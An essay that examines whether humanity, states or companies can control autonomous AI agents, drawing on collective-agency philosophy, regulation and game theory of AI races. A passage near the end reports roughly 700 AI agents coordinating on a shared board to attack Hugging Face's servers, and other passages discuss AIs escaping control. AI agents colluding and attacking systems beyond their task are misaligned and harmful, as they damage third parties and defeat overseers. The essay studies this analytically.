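# Whether humanity can act together to control autonomous AI agents, and the limits of regulation

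## The claim that "we" can control AI, and the two doubts about it

Participants in public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) often say that we must keep AI under control. Few people object, but the claim leaves out most of what a plan would need. It does not specify who "we" are, what means they would use, or whether they would control the companies that train AI models, the models themselves, or the software that acts on someone's behalf once that person has set it running. These questions have become practical because many AI systems now send messages, spend money and run code, while earlier systems only answered questions.

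The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives one of the fuller versions of the claim in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to measure and cap the computing power used for AI, by law and through features built into the chips. Developers of the riskiest systems would be strictly liable for harm and would have to give safety guarantees before building them. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce these rules because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

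It is clear enough what should be controlled (autonomous, general systems smarter than people) and by what means, but it is harder to tell who would do it. Aguirre writes that "humanity must decide" how far to go, and a few paragraphs later that we can take control "via our governments". These are different groups, because humanity, unlike a government, has no legislature that can pass a cap on computing power.

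### What an autonomous AI agent is

Computer scientists use the word "agent" very broadly. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, adopts a textbook definition that includes anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, which would seem to cover a thermostat. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents. Aguirre prefers a scale from passive tools that supply information to systems that act with little human input.

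The systems that worry people are towards the far end of that scale. An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and accounts, without a person approving each step.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched personal AI agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers on December 2. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. Meta and a startup called Instinct offer rival agents. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user has closed the chat. Ortiz (2026) adds in *Dots opens up* that a Dot can also sign in to websites with the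 user's stored passwords.

In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It looks up the shop's price-match policy, then waits for the user's approval before starting a refund request. The user approves only this last step and may not have known about the others. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that American subscribers can also approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. A Dot is therefore autonomous in the sense just given, though its user still supervises it at the points that OpenAI has marked as sensitive.

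Osogami proposes measuring this kind of autonomy by the number of actions an agent may take on its own, and having regulators limit that number. People can spot a harmful single action and exclude it when they build the agent, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions, each chosen to serve a goal, is safe, even if every action in it looks innocent. The limit would rise slowly as evidence of safety accumulates. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the regulator treats sequences of T actions as low-risk too and permits them.

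### Who "we" might be

Researchers call an AI system "aligned" if it does what we want, but Aguirre points out that the meaning depends on who "we" are. A system aligned with each user obeys that user, while a system aligned with humanity or society acts in the common interest and may have to go against the person giving it orders. Most commercial systems fall between the two, mostly obeying users but built to refuse some harmful or illegal requests.

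An AI that one party controls may be outside another party's control. In a later chapter of the essay, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre gives the example of ChatGPT refusing to help a user mix a poison. It would refuse an OpenAI employee as well. OpenAI intended this and most people would approve, but the software still does not do what its user told it to do. Aguirre concludes that a far more capable system is not under control unless it fully obeys some human chain of command, however good its reasons for refusing.

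At least five groups could be the "we" that keeps AI under control.

- Each user. OpenAI writes for this reader. The Japanese version of its launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), has a section whose heading means roughly "control always stays with you", with parts on permissions and on reviewing and approving actions. A user can have a good deal of control over one Dot and has none over anybody else's.
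- A company. OpenAI chooses which actions need approval, which of its models handles which task, and where it sells the product. Those choices reach every Dot. They do not reach Muse, Meta's competing agent.
- A state. A government can make rules for OpenAI and Meta alike, so far as it can enforce them. The December release took in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, so a product from one American company now comes under the laws of more than thirty other states.
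- A few powerful states acting together, such as the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Aguirre doubts that either would stop alone, since each expects the other to rush ahead.
- All people now alive. Aguirre reports that large majorities of the public, when asked, want slower and more careful AI development. That is an opinion many people share, and nobody has the job of turning it into a decision on behalf of everyone.

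It is easy to switch between these meanings of "we" without noticing. If someone argues that we can control AI because a company can switch off its own agents, their evidence is only about companies. Most of the disagreement is about whether the argument also applies to humanity.

### Full control, partial control and regulation

"Control" also has more than one meaning. Full control, the ability to set what every AI agent may do and to stop any of them, is a very high bar. OpenAI can presumably shut down all Dots, because they run on cloud computers it provides, but it would still be far from full control because it could do nothing about a Muse or an agent that a hobbyist runs at home.

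Partial control is the ability to change how often, how badly or how soon AI agents cause harm, but not to stop every agent. Suppose every large company that sells personal agents made them wait for approval before spending more than $100. The hobbyist's agent would be unaffected, but unwanted purchases would become rarer. Adding a spending cap would make the remaining ones smaller. Delaying each new release would postpone harm and give banks and shops time to prepare.

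Regulation means binding, enforceable rules made by one state or several together. It is one way to get control, but the two are different. OpenAI's approval step for purchases gives users some control without being regulation, because OpenAI could drop it at any time. If a state required the step and fined companies that left it out, that would be regulation, though it might still achieve little if the fines were trivial or users clicked "approve" without reading.

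### The missing controller

One doubt about the ordinary claim concerns the "we". As an argument it runs:

1. Controlling AI agents takes a controller: someone able to decide what the agents may do and to have the decision carried out.
2. Humanity is not an agent. It has no shared way of reaching decisions and no way of assigning people to carry them out.
3. So humanity cannot be the controller of AI agents.

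("Agent" in the second line has its older, philosophical sense of something that can decide and act. A company might qualify.)

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), relies on something close to this in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton thinks it inevitable that AI, or people augmented by AI, will succeed humanity as it is now. His argument has four steps. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. The argument needs the first step because anyone who could decide for everybody could decide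 to stop, and the other three steps would then no longer make succession inevitable.

Sutton's opening step conflates having a consensus with having a way to reach decisions. A parliament can reach decisions but very seldom has consensus, whereas the public that Aguirre describes has something like consensus about the pace of AI but no way of deciding on it. Only the lack of a decision procedure matters for the argument above, so evidence that people disagree about AI does not establish premise 2, nor does evidence that they agree refute it.

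The argument also leaves open whether a company, a state or a group of states could control AI. Sutton doubts this too, remarking that even citizens do not seem to control their nation states very much, but that is a separate claim and would need its own support.

If "control" means full control, premise 1 is hard to deny, because the ability to set what every AI agent may do has to belong to someone. The argument then depends on premise 2, which concerns whether humanity is, or could become, the sort of group that decides and acts. If "control" means partial control, premise 1 is easier to doubt, because it is much less obvious that making harm rarer requires anyone to be in charge.

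### Out of reach

The other doubt is about means, and it would remain even if there were a world government:

1. Rules bind only those whom someone can find and sanction.
2. Nobody can find and sanction some AI agents and the people who operate them.
3. So rules do not bind those agents and operators.

Lawyers had a similar dispute about the internet in the 1990s. In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), Jack Goldsmith describes "regulation skeptics" who held that states could not regulate online activity, partly because users could route around any territorial law. He illustrates their view with an invented Seattle company that sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* as a digital file. One buyer lives in Singapore, where in the example the novel counts as illegal pornography. On the skeptics' view, the company could send its files from somewhere that Singapore's courts and police cannot reach.

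Goldsmith rejects the skeptics' overall position but accepts something very like premise 1. The island of Tobago could pass a law that claimed to bind the whole world, Goldsmith writes, but the law's effective scope would depend on Tobago's ability to enforce it, generally against people with a presence or assets within its reach. Goldsmith thinks the skeptics took this point too far. Online dealings, like trade by post or telephone, take place between people in real places, and the skeptics underrated the legal tools states have long had for cases that cross borders. Goldsmith claims only that regulating such dealings is feasible and legitimate as a matter of jurisdiction, and takes no position on whether any given rule is a good idea.

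It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI agents. People at the Seattle company chose to sell the book, but nobody may have chosen a particular step that an autonomous agent takes. Usually, though, somebody built the agent, somebody set it running and somebody rents out the computer it runs on. A person who runs a downloaded model privately is also harder to trace than a shop that wants customers to find it.

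The argument depends on premise 2, and above all on how many "some" means. The premise would be true whether "some" meant three untraceable hobbyists or half of all agents. People also tend to go from "rules do not bind some agents" to "rules are useless", a step that the numbered argument does not contain. That step requires the further premise that a rule must bind everyone to be worth having.

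### The reply to both doubts

Defenders of regulation can accept both conclusions and still answer that neither settles much:

1. People want control over AI agents for the sake of its results: harm that is rarer, milder, or late enough to prepare for.
2. Many parties acting separately, under rules that some people escape, can bring about such results.
3. So control worth having requires neither a single controller nor complete enforcement.

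The reply replaces full control by humanity with partial control by whoever can exercise it. Patel makes roughly this argument to Sutton about AI development as a whole. Patel agrees with all four steps of Sutton's argument but still wants to change the course of AI, as far as possible, so that it goes well for people. Patel compares this to raising children. Parents cannot settle how a child's life will go, or agree with other parents on what true morality is, but they can still teach honesty.

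Some evidence on enforcement comes from internet censorship. Bambauer (2012), a legal scholar, observes that governments do not need perfect censorship to achieve their aims. Tools for getting around the blocks exist, but most internet users are not technically sophisticated and find them a burden to install and keep updated. A government can therefore usually keep most people away from some material by restricting ordinary browsing, and it can tolerate the few who get through.

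Aguirre gives a reason to question premise 2. For several of the risks in the essay, it is hard to see what regulation would help. It is unclear whether regulation would stop companies from replacing their workers with AI, people from letting AI run their companies, or governments from using AI for surveillance and weapons. Governments would have to restrain themselves, since they make the rules.

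But the reply depends mainly on premise 1, and on how harm from AI agents adds up. The censor can ignore the few who get through because each does the censor little damage. Fraud by AI agents may be similar. If rules prevent nine frauds in ten, people lose far less money, and the tenth fraud does not cancel that benefit. Aguirre and Osogami are mostly concerned with a system capable enough to take control from people permanently or cause human extinction. If one such system is enough to do this, preventing nine in ten still leaves the outcome people most wanted to avoid. Partial control then helps only so far as it makes that one system less likely or delays it until there is a better defence.

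## What makes a group able to act, and whether humanity qualifies

If one very capable AI system could do irreversible harm, people have reason to want more than partial control, and humanity as a whole is the obvious candidate to exercise it. To do that, humanity would have to be able to make decisions. Philosophers have worked out fairly exact conditions under which a group can decide things. Most companies meet them, but on nearly every account humanity does not. Philosophers agree much less about what follows, and some hold that humanity can have abilities, or even duties, without being able to decide anything.

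### Conditions for a collective agent

List's *Group agency and social ontology* summarises the best-known account, which List and the philosopher Philip Pettit gave in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. In their account, an agent of any kind has representations of how things are and motivations about how they should be, and acts to close the gap when the two differ. One example is a small robot that moves around a table and stands up any cylinder it finds lying on its side. A group is an agent if its members organise themselves so that the group forms representations and motivations and acts on them. The group needs no mind beyond those of its members. List says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, so a company believes things only because of what its staff think, write down and do.

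Pettit and David Schweikard (2006) described in more detail how people build such a group. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What ‘We’?*, quotes their conditions before amending them. The members jointly set common goals and a way of adding new ones. They also set up a body of judgements to guide action towards those goals, with a way of revising it. Finally, they settle who will act on a given occasion, which might be everyone, a few members or somebody they hire.

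Lawford-Smith thinks this asks too much, because of the word "jointly". For Pettit and Schweikard, people act jointly only if each intends the group to reach some end, intends to do their own part, believes the others intend to do theirs, and intends to do their part because of that belief. Most people who work for a large company have never done anything like this about the company's goals. Surely, Lawford-Smith says, one person can sometimes act on the group's behalf. Her weaker conditions are:

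1. Somebody, alone or with others, establishes goals that do not conflict and are meant to be common, along with a procedure for assigning roles that serve those goals.
2. At least two people intend the goals, the procedure and its outputs to bear on their own decisions.
3. Somebody among these people uses the procedure to assign roles to those in condition 2.

"Bear on" is deliberately mild, so a member can take the group's decision into account and still do something else that matters more to them. Lawford-Smith says forming such a group is not particularly hard, and a book club with an organiser who tells people when it is their turn to host would probably qualify. Each condition is meant to be necessary, so a group that fails any one does not qualify.

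### A company, a state, the UN and humanity

A company easily qualifies as a group that can act. Its founders set its goals and create a board and a chain of managers. The managers assign tasks, and employees let instructions from above affect what they do at work, even if they care nothing for the goals. The decision to open Dots to cheaper subscriptions was OpenAI's, even though many of its staff presumably had no say and some may have thought it a mistake.

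States also qualify, though they have more difficulty meeting the requirement that goals do not conflict. One ministry may subsidise data centres while another tries to cut electricity use, but a constitution gives the state a way to settle such conflicts, even if it takes years. The second condition requires only two people, so it matters little that many residents obey the law grudgingly or break it when they can. A state whose officials, judges and soldiers follow its decisions is a collective agent even if much of the population does not feel bound by them.

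People often treat the United Nations as humanity's representative. Its Charter lists common goals, such as keeping the peace, and sets out procedures. The Security Council can make decisions that bind all member states if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members uses its veto. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote, can mostly only make recommendations. Member states take these decisions and recommendations into account to some degree, and the Secretary-General assigns work to the staff. So the UN also seems to qualify as a group that can act.

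Although the UN is a collective agent, its members are 193 states, not the people who live in them, and it can act against a permanent member only with that member's consent. China and the United States, whose conduct matters most here, both hold vetoes, so the UN could order a halt to AI development only if both allowed it.

Humanity does not meet all three conditions. The members of a collective agent are the people who let its procedure affect their decisions, and no procedure affects the decisions of everyone alive, or nearly everyone. Anyone could meet the first condition by publishing a plan for the world, with goals meant for everybody and a procedure for assigning roles. If a friend then took the plan seriously and accepted a role under it, all three conditions would be met, but only by a group of two. Lawford-Smith says that "humanity", "the affluent" and "the global community" clearly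 meet neither the original conditions nor the weaker ones.

This reflects how people have organised themselves so far, and a world federation might change it. The philosopher Bill Wringe, who is more sympathetic than most to the idea that humanity has duties, mentions that possibility in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*. He adds that anyone who says humanity already has such a structure would need to argue for it at length.

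### When the votes do not add up

Having a procedure is not enough if it produces judgements that nobody can act on. Suppose three governments agree to vote on AI models that worry them. They will halt a model if, and only if, it is dangerous and the evidence about it is sound. These are separate questions, since a government might be convinced that a model is dangerous while thinking the tests so far are too poor to justify a halt. They vote as follows:

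| | Is this model dangerous? | Is the evidence sound? | Halt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government B | Yes | No | No |
| Government C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each government is consistent, and none has lied or made a mistake. Yet the majority view is that the model is dangerous, the evidence is sound, and the model should go ahead, which contradicts the rule all three accepted. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Adding governments does not solve it, because 192 governments split evenly among these three patterns of opinion would produce the same majorities.

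Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* describes two ways to resolve this. The members can vote on the premises and let the results settle the conclusion, or they can debate the premises and then vote only on the conclusion. With the same opinions, the three governments would halt the model under the first procedure and let it go ahead under the second. Pettit calls the ideal of deliberative democracy "inherently ambiguous" because saying that a group should deliberate and then decide democratically doesn't specify which procedure it should use.

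Both procedures have drawbacks. Voting on the premises commits the group to a halt that two of its three members, B and C, think is wrong. It also gives them a reason to misreport their views. If B falsely says that the model is not dangerous, the first premise fails by two votes to one and B gets the outcome it wanted. Voting on the conclusion avoids both problems but leaves the group without agreed reasons for its decision. The group cannot tell the developer what was wrong with the case for halting, and if it has to decide next month whether to warn hospitals about the same model, the first vote will not help.

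List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no method of combining votes can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of opinions from each voter, give every voter the same weight, treat every question the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. Voting on the premises treats the questions differently, because the group never counts votes on the conclusion. Letting a chair decide gives one voter more weight than the others.

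So the group has to settle in advance which judgements take priority, and its members have to accept the result even when most of them would have voted the other way. That is a lot to ask of three governments whose companies compete with one another. This is also why "bear on" may be too weak here. A group whose members always acted on their own judgement when it mattered could satisfy Lawford-Smith's conditions and still never halt anything.

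### Ord's reply: no group is fully coherent

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on threats to humanity's survival, argues in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (Ord, 2020) that it would be unfair to require humanity to be more consistent than groups that everyone accepts as agents. He concedes that humanity is not a coherent agent, because people disagree deeply about what to do, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they obviously should. But "this is true of all collective agents", and people still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities.

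Ord is right about coherence, but a company differs from humanity in being committed to coherence, whether or not it has achieved it. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, uses a test from the philosopher Carol Rovane, on which a group agent exists once there is a commitment to making the group's beliefs and preferences fit together overall, even if the group hasn't yet succeeded. A company whose directors quarrel all year still has a board, and if the board approves two incompatible plans, somebody is supposed to sort it out. Humanity has no board, and nobody is responsible for reconciling two billion people who want one thing with two billion who want the opposite.

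This may not matter for some of Ord's purposes. He compares humanity, about 200,000 years into the million or so that a typical species survives, to an adolescent who is gaining strength quickly and taking foolish risks. The comparison can be useful as a diagnosis. He can also reasonably ask what people could accomplish if they acted together, since that leaves open whether they can. But his claim that we can pull back from the brink if we choose requires an agent that can make that choice.

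*The Precipice*, Ord's book of the same year, goes somewhat further. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, quotes a passage that treats humanity as "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", which includes the dead and the unborn. Sandberg tries to develop the idea. One objection is that humanity chooses nothing, because general laws of economics or sociology determine what it does as a whole, much as the pressure of a gas does not depend on how any one molecule moves. Sandberg replies that small groups sometimes change the large pattern. In 1944, a particular group of people with their own ideas met at Bretton Woods and set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which have shaped the world economy since.

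The reply answers the objection, but it shows only that some people can change what humanity does, which is weaker than showing that humanity decides. Sandberg also cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a case of coordination achieving global change, but its parties were states, each already a collective agent. Sandberg accepts that humanity's capacity for self-control is doubtful, because its institutions have too little control over what states do, and suggests that humanity might become an autonomous agent in future. That seems about right, so the argument about the missing controller still holds for now.

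### Shared opinion is not a decision

A more popular reply is that people already agree. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's November 2026 comparison of surveys includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Both polls cover only Americans, but suppose the whole world felt the same way.

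Collins argues that humanity would not have made a decision even if every human being decided to halt climate change. This would be true even if one person raised a banner saying that humanity will do it and others rallied to it, each encouraged by the rest. No rule sets how many people would have been enough, so there is no fact about whether 64% would have counted. Saying that "humanity decided" explains nothing beyond what "each person decided" already explains. And each person has the final say only over their own decision, with nothing at the level of the group controlling any of them.

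If 52% vote to leave a treaty in a binding referendum, the state has decided to leave, because the law said beforehand what would count as a decision and who had to carry it out. A poll lacks such a procedure, though it can influence a body that has one. A legislator who reads that 64% of voters want AI to slow down may well act on it, but the legislature would then be making the decision.

In November 2026 several AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios reported on November 25 that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, think humanity will hand over such power and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's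 chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

The people in this quarrel discussed what humans should keep or give up, but none of them had the authority to decide that for humanity. If they had all agreed, several companies would merely have had the same policy. Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. A legislature could draw that line in law. Without such a law, people might cross the line gradually, as hospitals, banks and users each found it convenient to let software make decisions. Power would then have passed to AI without anyone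 having decided to transfer it, and it would be misleading to say that humanity had chosen this.

### Whether an unorganised group can have duties

"We must control AI" also sounds like a statement of duty, which raises the question of whose duty it is. A case described by the philosopher Virginia Held in 1970 suggests that it could be humanity's, even if humanity is not a group that can act. Seven strangers are sitting in a subway car when the second smallest pushes the smallest to the floor, then beats and strangles the victim. The other five watch and do nothing, and after five minutes the victim is dead. None of the five could have subdued the attacker alone, but two or more of them very probably could have done so without serious injury. They had no leader and no procedure for making decisions. Held concludes that they still had an obligation, together, to stop the attack, and that they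 share the blame for failing.

Most people will probably agree that something went badly wrong in that car. Lawford-Smith agrees, but thinks we can say what it was without giving the group a duty. A duty falls only on something that could carry it out, and an unorganised group cannot even try. The bystanders lacked responsiveness. A responsive person notices that some good can come about only if several people act, watches what the others are doing and fits in with them. Each bystander can have a duty to be responsive.

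An individual's duty in such cases often depends on what others do. Lawford-Smith imagines three friends who come across a broken-down car that needs all three of them to push it. Two dislike the driver and refuse to help. The third has no duty to push alone, because it would be useless, but would have one if the others joined in. An AI company may be in the same position if it can do nothing useful by stopping alone, and a company in a race with others will readily make that argument.

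The subway is also an unusually easy case, because presumably everyone wants the attack to stop and the way to stop it is obvious. Lawford-Smith points out that climate change is different, because an ideal plan would give people very different roles from the ones they come up with separately. The same seems true of AI. Any sensible plan would give quite different jobs to a chip maker, a legislator, an engineer and somebody who pays for a Dot, and many of these people do not think there is anything to stop.

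Where responsiveness is not enough, Lawford-Smith says, individuals should take steps towards building an organised group that can act. They can signal that they are willing if others are, respond when somebody else starts, and persuade the reluctant. This often takes little effort, since a signal may be just a nod or a name on a website. It may also fail, as when bystanders to an attack are all willing to help but disagree about who should get closest to the attacker. Lawford-Smith accepts this. She also thinks that if no individual or organised group could have prevented a disaster, we may not even call the suffering "avoidable", because nobody controlled the outcome.

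Collins agrees that humanity has no duties but argues that it does have abilities. On her account, an unorganised group can bring about a result if each member is able to do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce it. For example, if Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, they can play a duet together, even if they have never met. Fifty philosophers who are poor at darts are not able to produce fifty bull's-eyes, because although each can throw towards the board and might hit the centre, they would not do so reliably. A group can have an ability without the will to use it. Humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday, even though nobody expects this to happen.

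By this test, humanity is probably able to stop training more powerful AI models. Every engineer, executive and investor can refuse to go ahead, and if they all refused, the training would stop. Collins thinks it is politically useful to make claims like this, because people otherwise say they are unable to act when they are only unwilling. The claim corrects fatalism about AI, but there is still no controller, because nobody is in a position to decide whether humanity will use this ability.

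Collins next argues that only something that can make decisions can have obligations. When we make a demand of a person, a company or a state, we presuppose that it can decide how to respond, which is why nobody makes demands of volcanoes. Wringe answers arguments of this kind by saying that a demand can be addressed to many agents rather than one, as when someone shouts "you" at a crowd and means all of them.

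Wringe applies the same thought to the word "can". Lawford-Smith uses it for things that an agent could try to do and would probably succeed at. But several people can lift a heavy rock together even if they do not form an additional agent. To show that this second sense matters for blame, Wringe describes a boat that starts to sink close to shore. The crew could land the passengers who can't swim safely if those who can swim got out, but one swimmer leaving would not be enough, and there is no time to set up a way of deciding. If the swimmers stay put and the others drown, the swimmers cannot excuse themselves by saying that they could not have prevented it. Wringe thinks an attractive explanation is that the swimmers had a collective duty to save the boat, and that each swimmer's duty to jump derived from it.

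The explanation is attractive, but Wringe admits that we don't have to accept it. We could say only that each swimmer had a duty to jump. As in the subway case, every swimmer can also see what to do. Another philosopher, Felix Pinkert, holds that people are jointly able to do something only if they have suitable beliefs about their own parts in it. Humanity would very likely fail that requirement for a problem as complicated as climate change, so Wringe has to reject it, and does. Lawford-Smith says that the German soldiers of 1940, who did not trust one another enough to organise a coup, could not have stopped Hitler. Wringe thinks that in the plural sense they could have, because they would have succeeded if each had tried in the right way. He says fear and the risk of betrayal may be what excuses them.

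Wringe's boat example shows that lacking a decision procedure does not always excuse a group, but it gives much weaker support for a duty on eight billion people, most of whom could not work out their own share. The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. Lawford-Smith notes that she and Wringe both tell individuals to help organise, though for different reasons. They would disagree more after a catastrophe. If AI agents did terrible damage that no existing body could have prevented, Wringe and Collins, unlike Lawford-Smith, could still say that humanity had been able to prevent it.

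### Who speaks for "we"

Political critics object to the word "we" for a different reason. In statements such as "we are building AI" or "we must govern it", the word covers both the people who make the decisions and the people who merely live with them. Ericson, Carli and colleagues, in *AI Policy for Whom?*, argue that the interests of large companies shape AI policy more than democratic deliberation does, partly through lobbying. Their remedy is openly anti-capitalist and includes democratic control over technological infrastructure, but a reader who doubts it can still take their observation about corporate influence seriously.

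European data protection law relies heavily on individual consent, and Ericson and colleagues think meaningful consent is nearly impossible when systems are so complex and companies know so much more than users. They also say that the European Union's AI Act mostly assesses harm to individuals and has no framework for harm to communities. Such rules treat citizens as isolated users rather than members of a political community. If that is right, the law lets people consent individually but does little to help them decide anything together.

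*Us and artificial intelligence* (Guglielmo, Ahrweller and colleagues, 2025), which followed a workshop in Valencia, raises a similar worry that market priorities often drive AI development at the expense of democratic participation. It adds that efforts to involve the public can themselves leave people out. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) reports in *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) that communities in a growing number of countries are mobilising against large data centres, while developers release some of the most advanced systems only to selected companies. The people affected have little real influence over the building of data centres or the release of these systems.

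Meeting the conditions for collective agency would not resolve this criticism. Lawford-Smith's first condition allows one person to set the goals for everybody, and a dictatorship can meet all three conditions. In a world organised well enough to control AI, a handful of governments or companies could do the controlling and call it humanity's decision. People who want humanity to become a collective agent therefore need to say who would write its procedure and how everyone else could change it.

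### Whether cooperating AI agents qualify

None of the conditions is biological, so a group of AI agents might also meet them. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) discusses roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately. About 700 of them later attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents found a shared message board and developed conventions on it, such as markers for ownership, pausing and vetoes. Some became coordinators and assigned tasks, which other agents often passed on. Projects and conventions outlasted the agents that started them.

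Grinbaum places the result between a corporate agent and a mere statistical total. Agents treated what they read on the board as a reason to act. One agreed to do a risky task and tried to delay it, but relented when another agent reminded it of the commitment. In its reasoning about the task, it wrote "We should obey collective". But the membership kept changing, and the group had no unified procedure for reaching decisions.

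Lawford-Smith's second and third conditions seem nearly satisfied, at least if software can have intentions. Grinbaum treats the agents' written reasoning as a record of the reasons they gave, not as a reliable account of what went on inside them. List and Pettit's example of a table-tidying robot suggests that even a simple system can have aims. The first condition is harder for the whole group to meet, because no agent set common goals and a procedure for all 1,200. A smaller group might do better. A coordinator with a project, a way of assigning tasks and two agents that followed its instructions would come close to forming a collective agent, even though the whole group was not one. Rovane's test is harder to apply because it depends on what the agents would do if they found contradictions in their shared judgements, and in particular on whether any of them would treat these as the group's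 problem to fix.

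## Why developers who fear a race may still run it

Humanity as a whole cannot decide to slow AI down, but each of the few companies and states that build the most capable systems can decide for itself. Many of the people who run these companies say the pace worries them, yet they keep going. Some may be insincere, but sincere people could also end up doing the same thing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two ways this could happen, and each calls for a different remedy.

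### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. Each scores the possible outcomes by everything it cares about, including its own share of any disaster. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Whether either has reason to hold back depends on the remaining score, which a developer gets if it races while its rival holds back.

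| A developer's score | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |
| Race (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |

If a developer that races alone gets 5, racing is the better choice whatever its rival does. The developer gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 each would get if both held back. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains a point by racing.

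If a lone racer gets only 3, the developers are in an assurance game, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A developer that thinks there is a 60% chance its rival will hold back will therefore race, even though it wants both of them to hold back.

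More parties make this harder. Suppose there are six, and a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for the rest. Each party now needs at least a 2/3 chance that all five others will hold back. If their choices are independent, it must be about 92% confident in each of them, because 0.92 to the fifth power is about 2/3. Confidence of only 2/3 in each would leave a 13% chance that all five held back. The requirement is lower if the parties' choices tend to go together, for instance because they all rely on the same inspectors, or if a party is too far behind for its racing to matter to the others.

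### Which game developers are in

The news site Axios called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It reasoned that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That is also true of the assurance game, in which a player who slows alone also gets 0. To tell which game the companies are in, we would need to know whether a company would still want to race after all its rivals had stopped.

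Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state would be better off not building superintelligence if it could count on other states not to build it either. They call this situation a trust dilemma, or assurance game. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage, but in that case its rivals might attack its data centres before it finished. It could also lose control of a system stronger than any army, which would be a catastrophe. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

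A state that fears losing control of a superintelligence might still build one. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States abstains, and it considers that outcome just as bad. Going ahead then looks safer. If the chance of China building one fell below 10%, the same fears would be a reason to stop.

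*The Manhattan Trap* uses illustrative payoffs that favor restraint much more than those above: 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for a lone restrainer. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile for two parties if each has only about 11% confidence (1/9) that the other will hold back. With six parties, each needs about 64% confidence in each of the others. Nobody has measured either set of payoffs, so the resulting thresholds are not estimates, but they show that the trust required depends on how much worse a race is than mutual restraint, which developers disagree about.

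Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a lone racer who wins safely gets 6. If the racer counts a catastrophe as 0, racing alone is worth about 5 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the racer counts it as −14, racing alone is worth 3 and the game is an assurance game. The risk is the same in both cases, and only the racer's view of how bad a catastrophe would be differs.

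In their own model, Roussel and colleagues also vary the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Four situations come out of it:

- If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses without needing to trust the other.
- If both fear it too little, both race, even when they expect this to end badly. This is likeliest when they are nearly level.
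- In between, there is a region where both would pause if they trusted each other, as in the assurance game.
- There is also a lopsided region where the leader is frightened enough to pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

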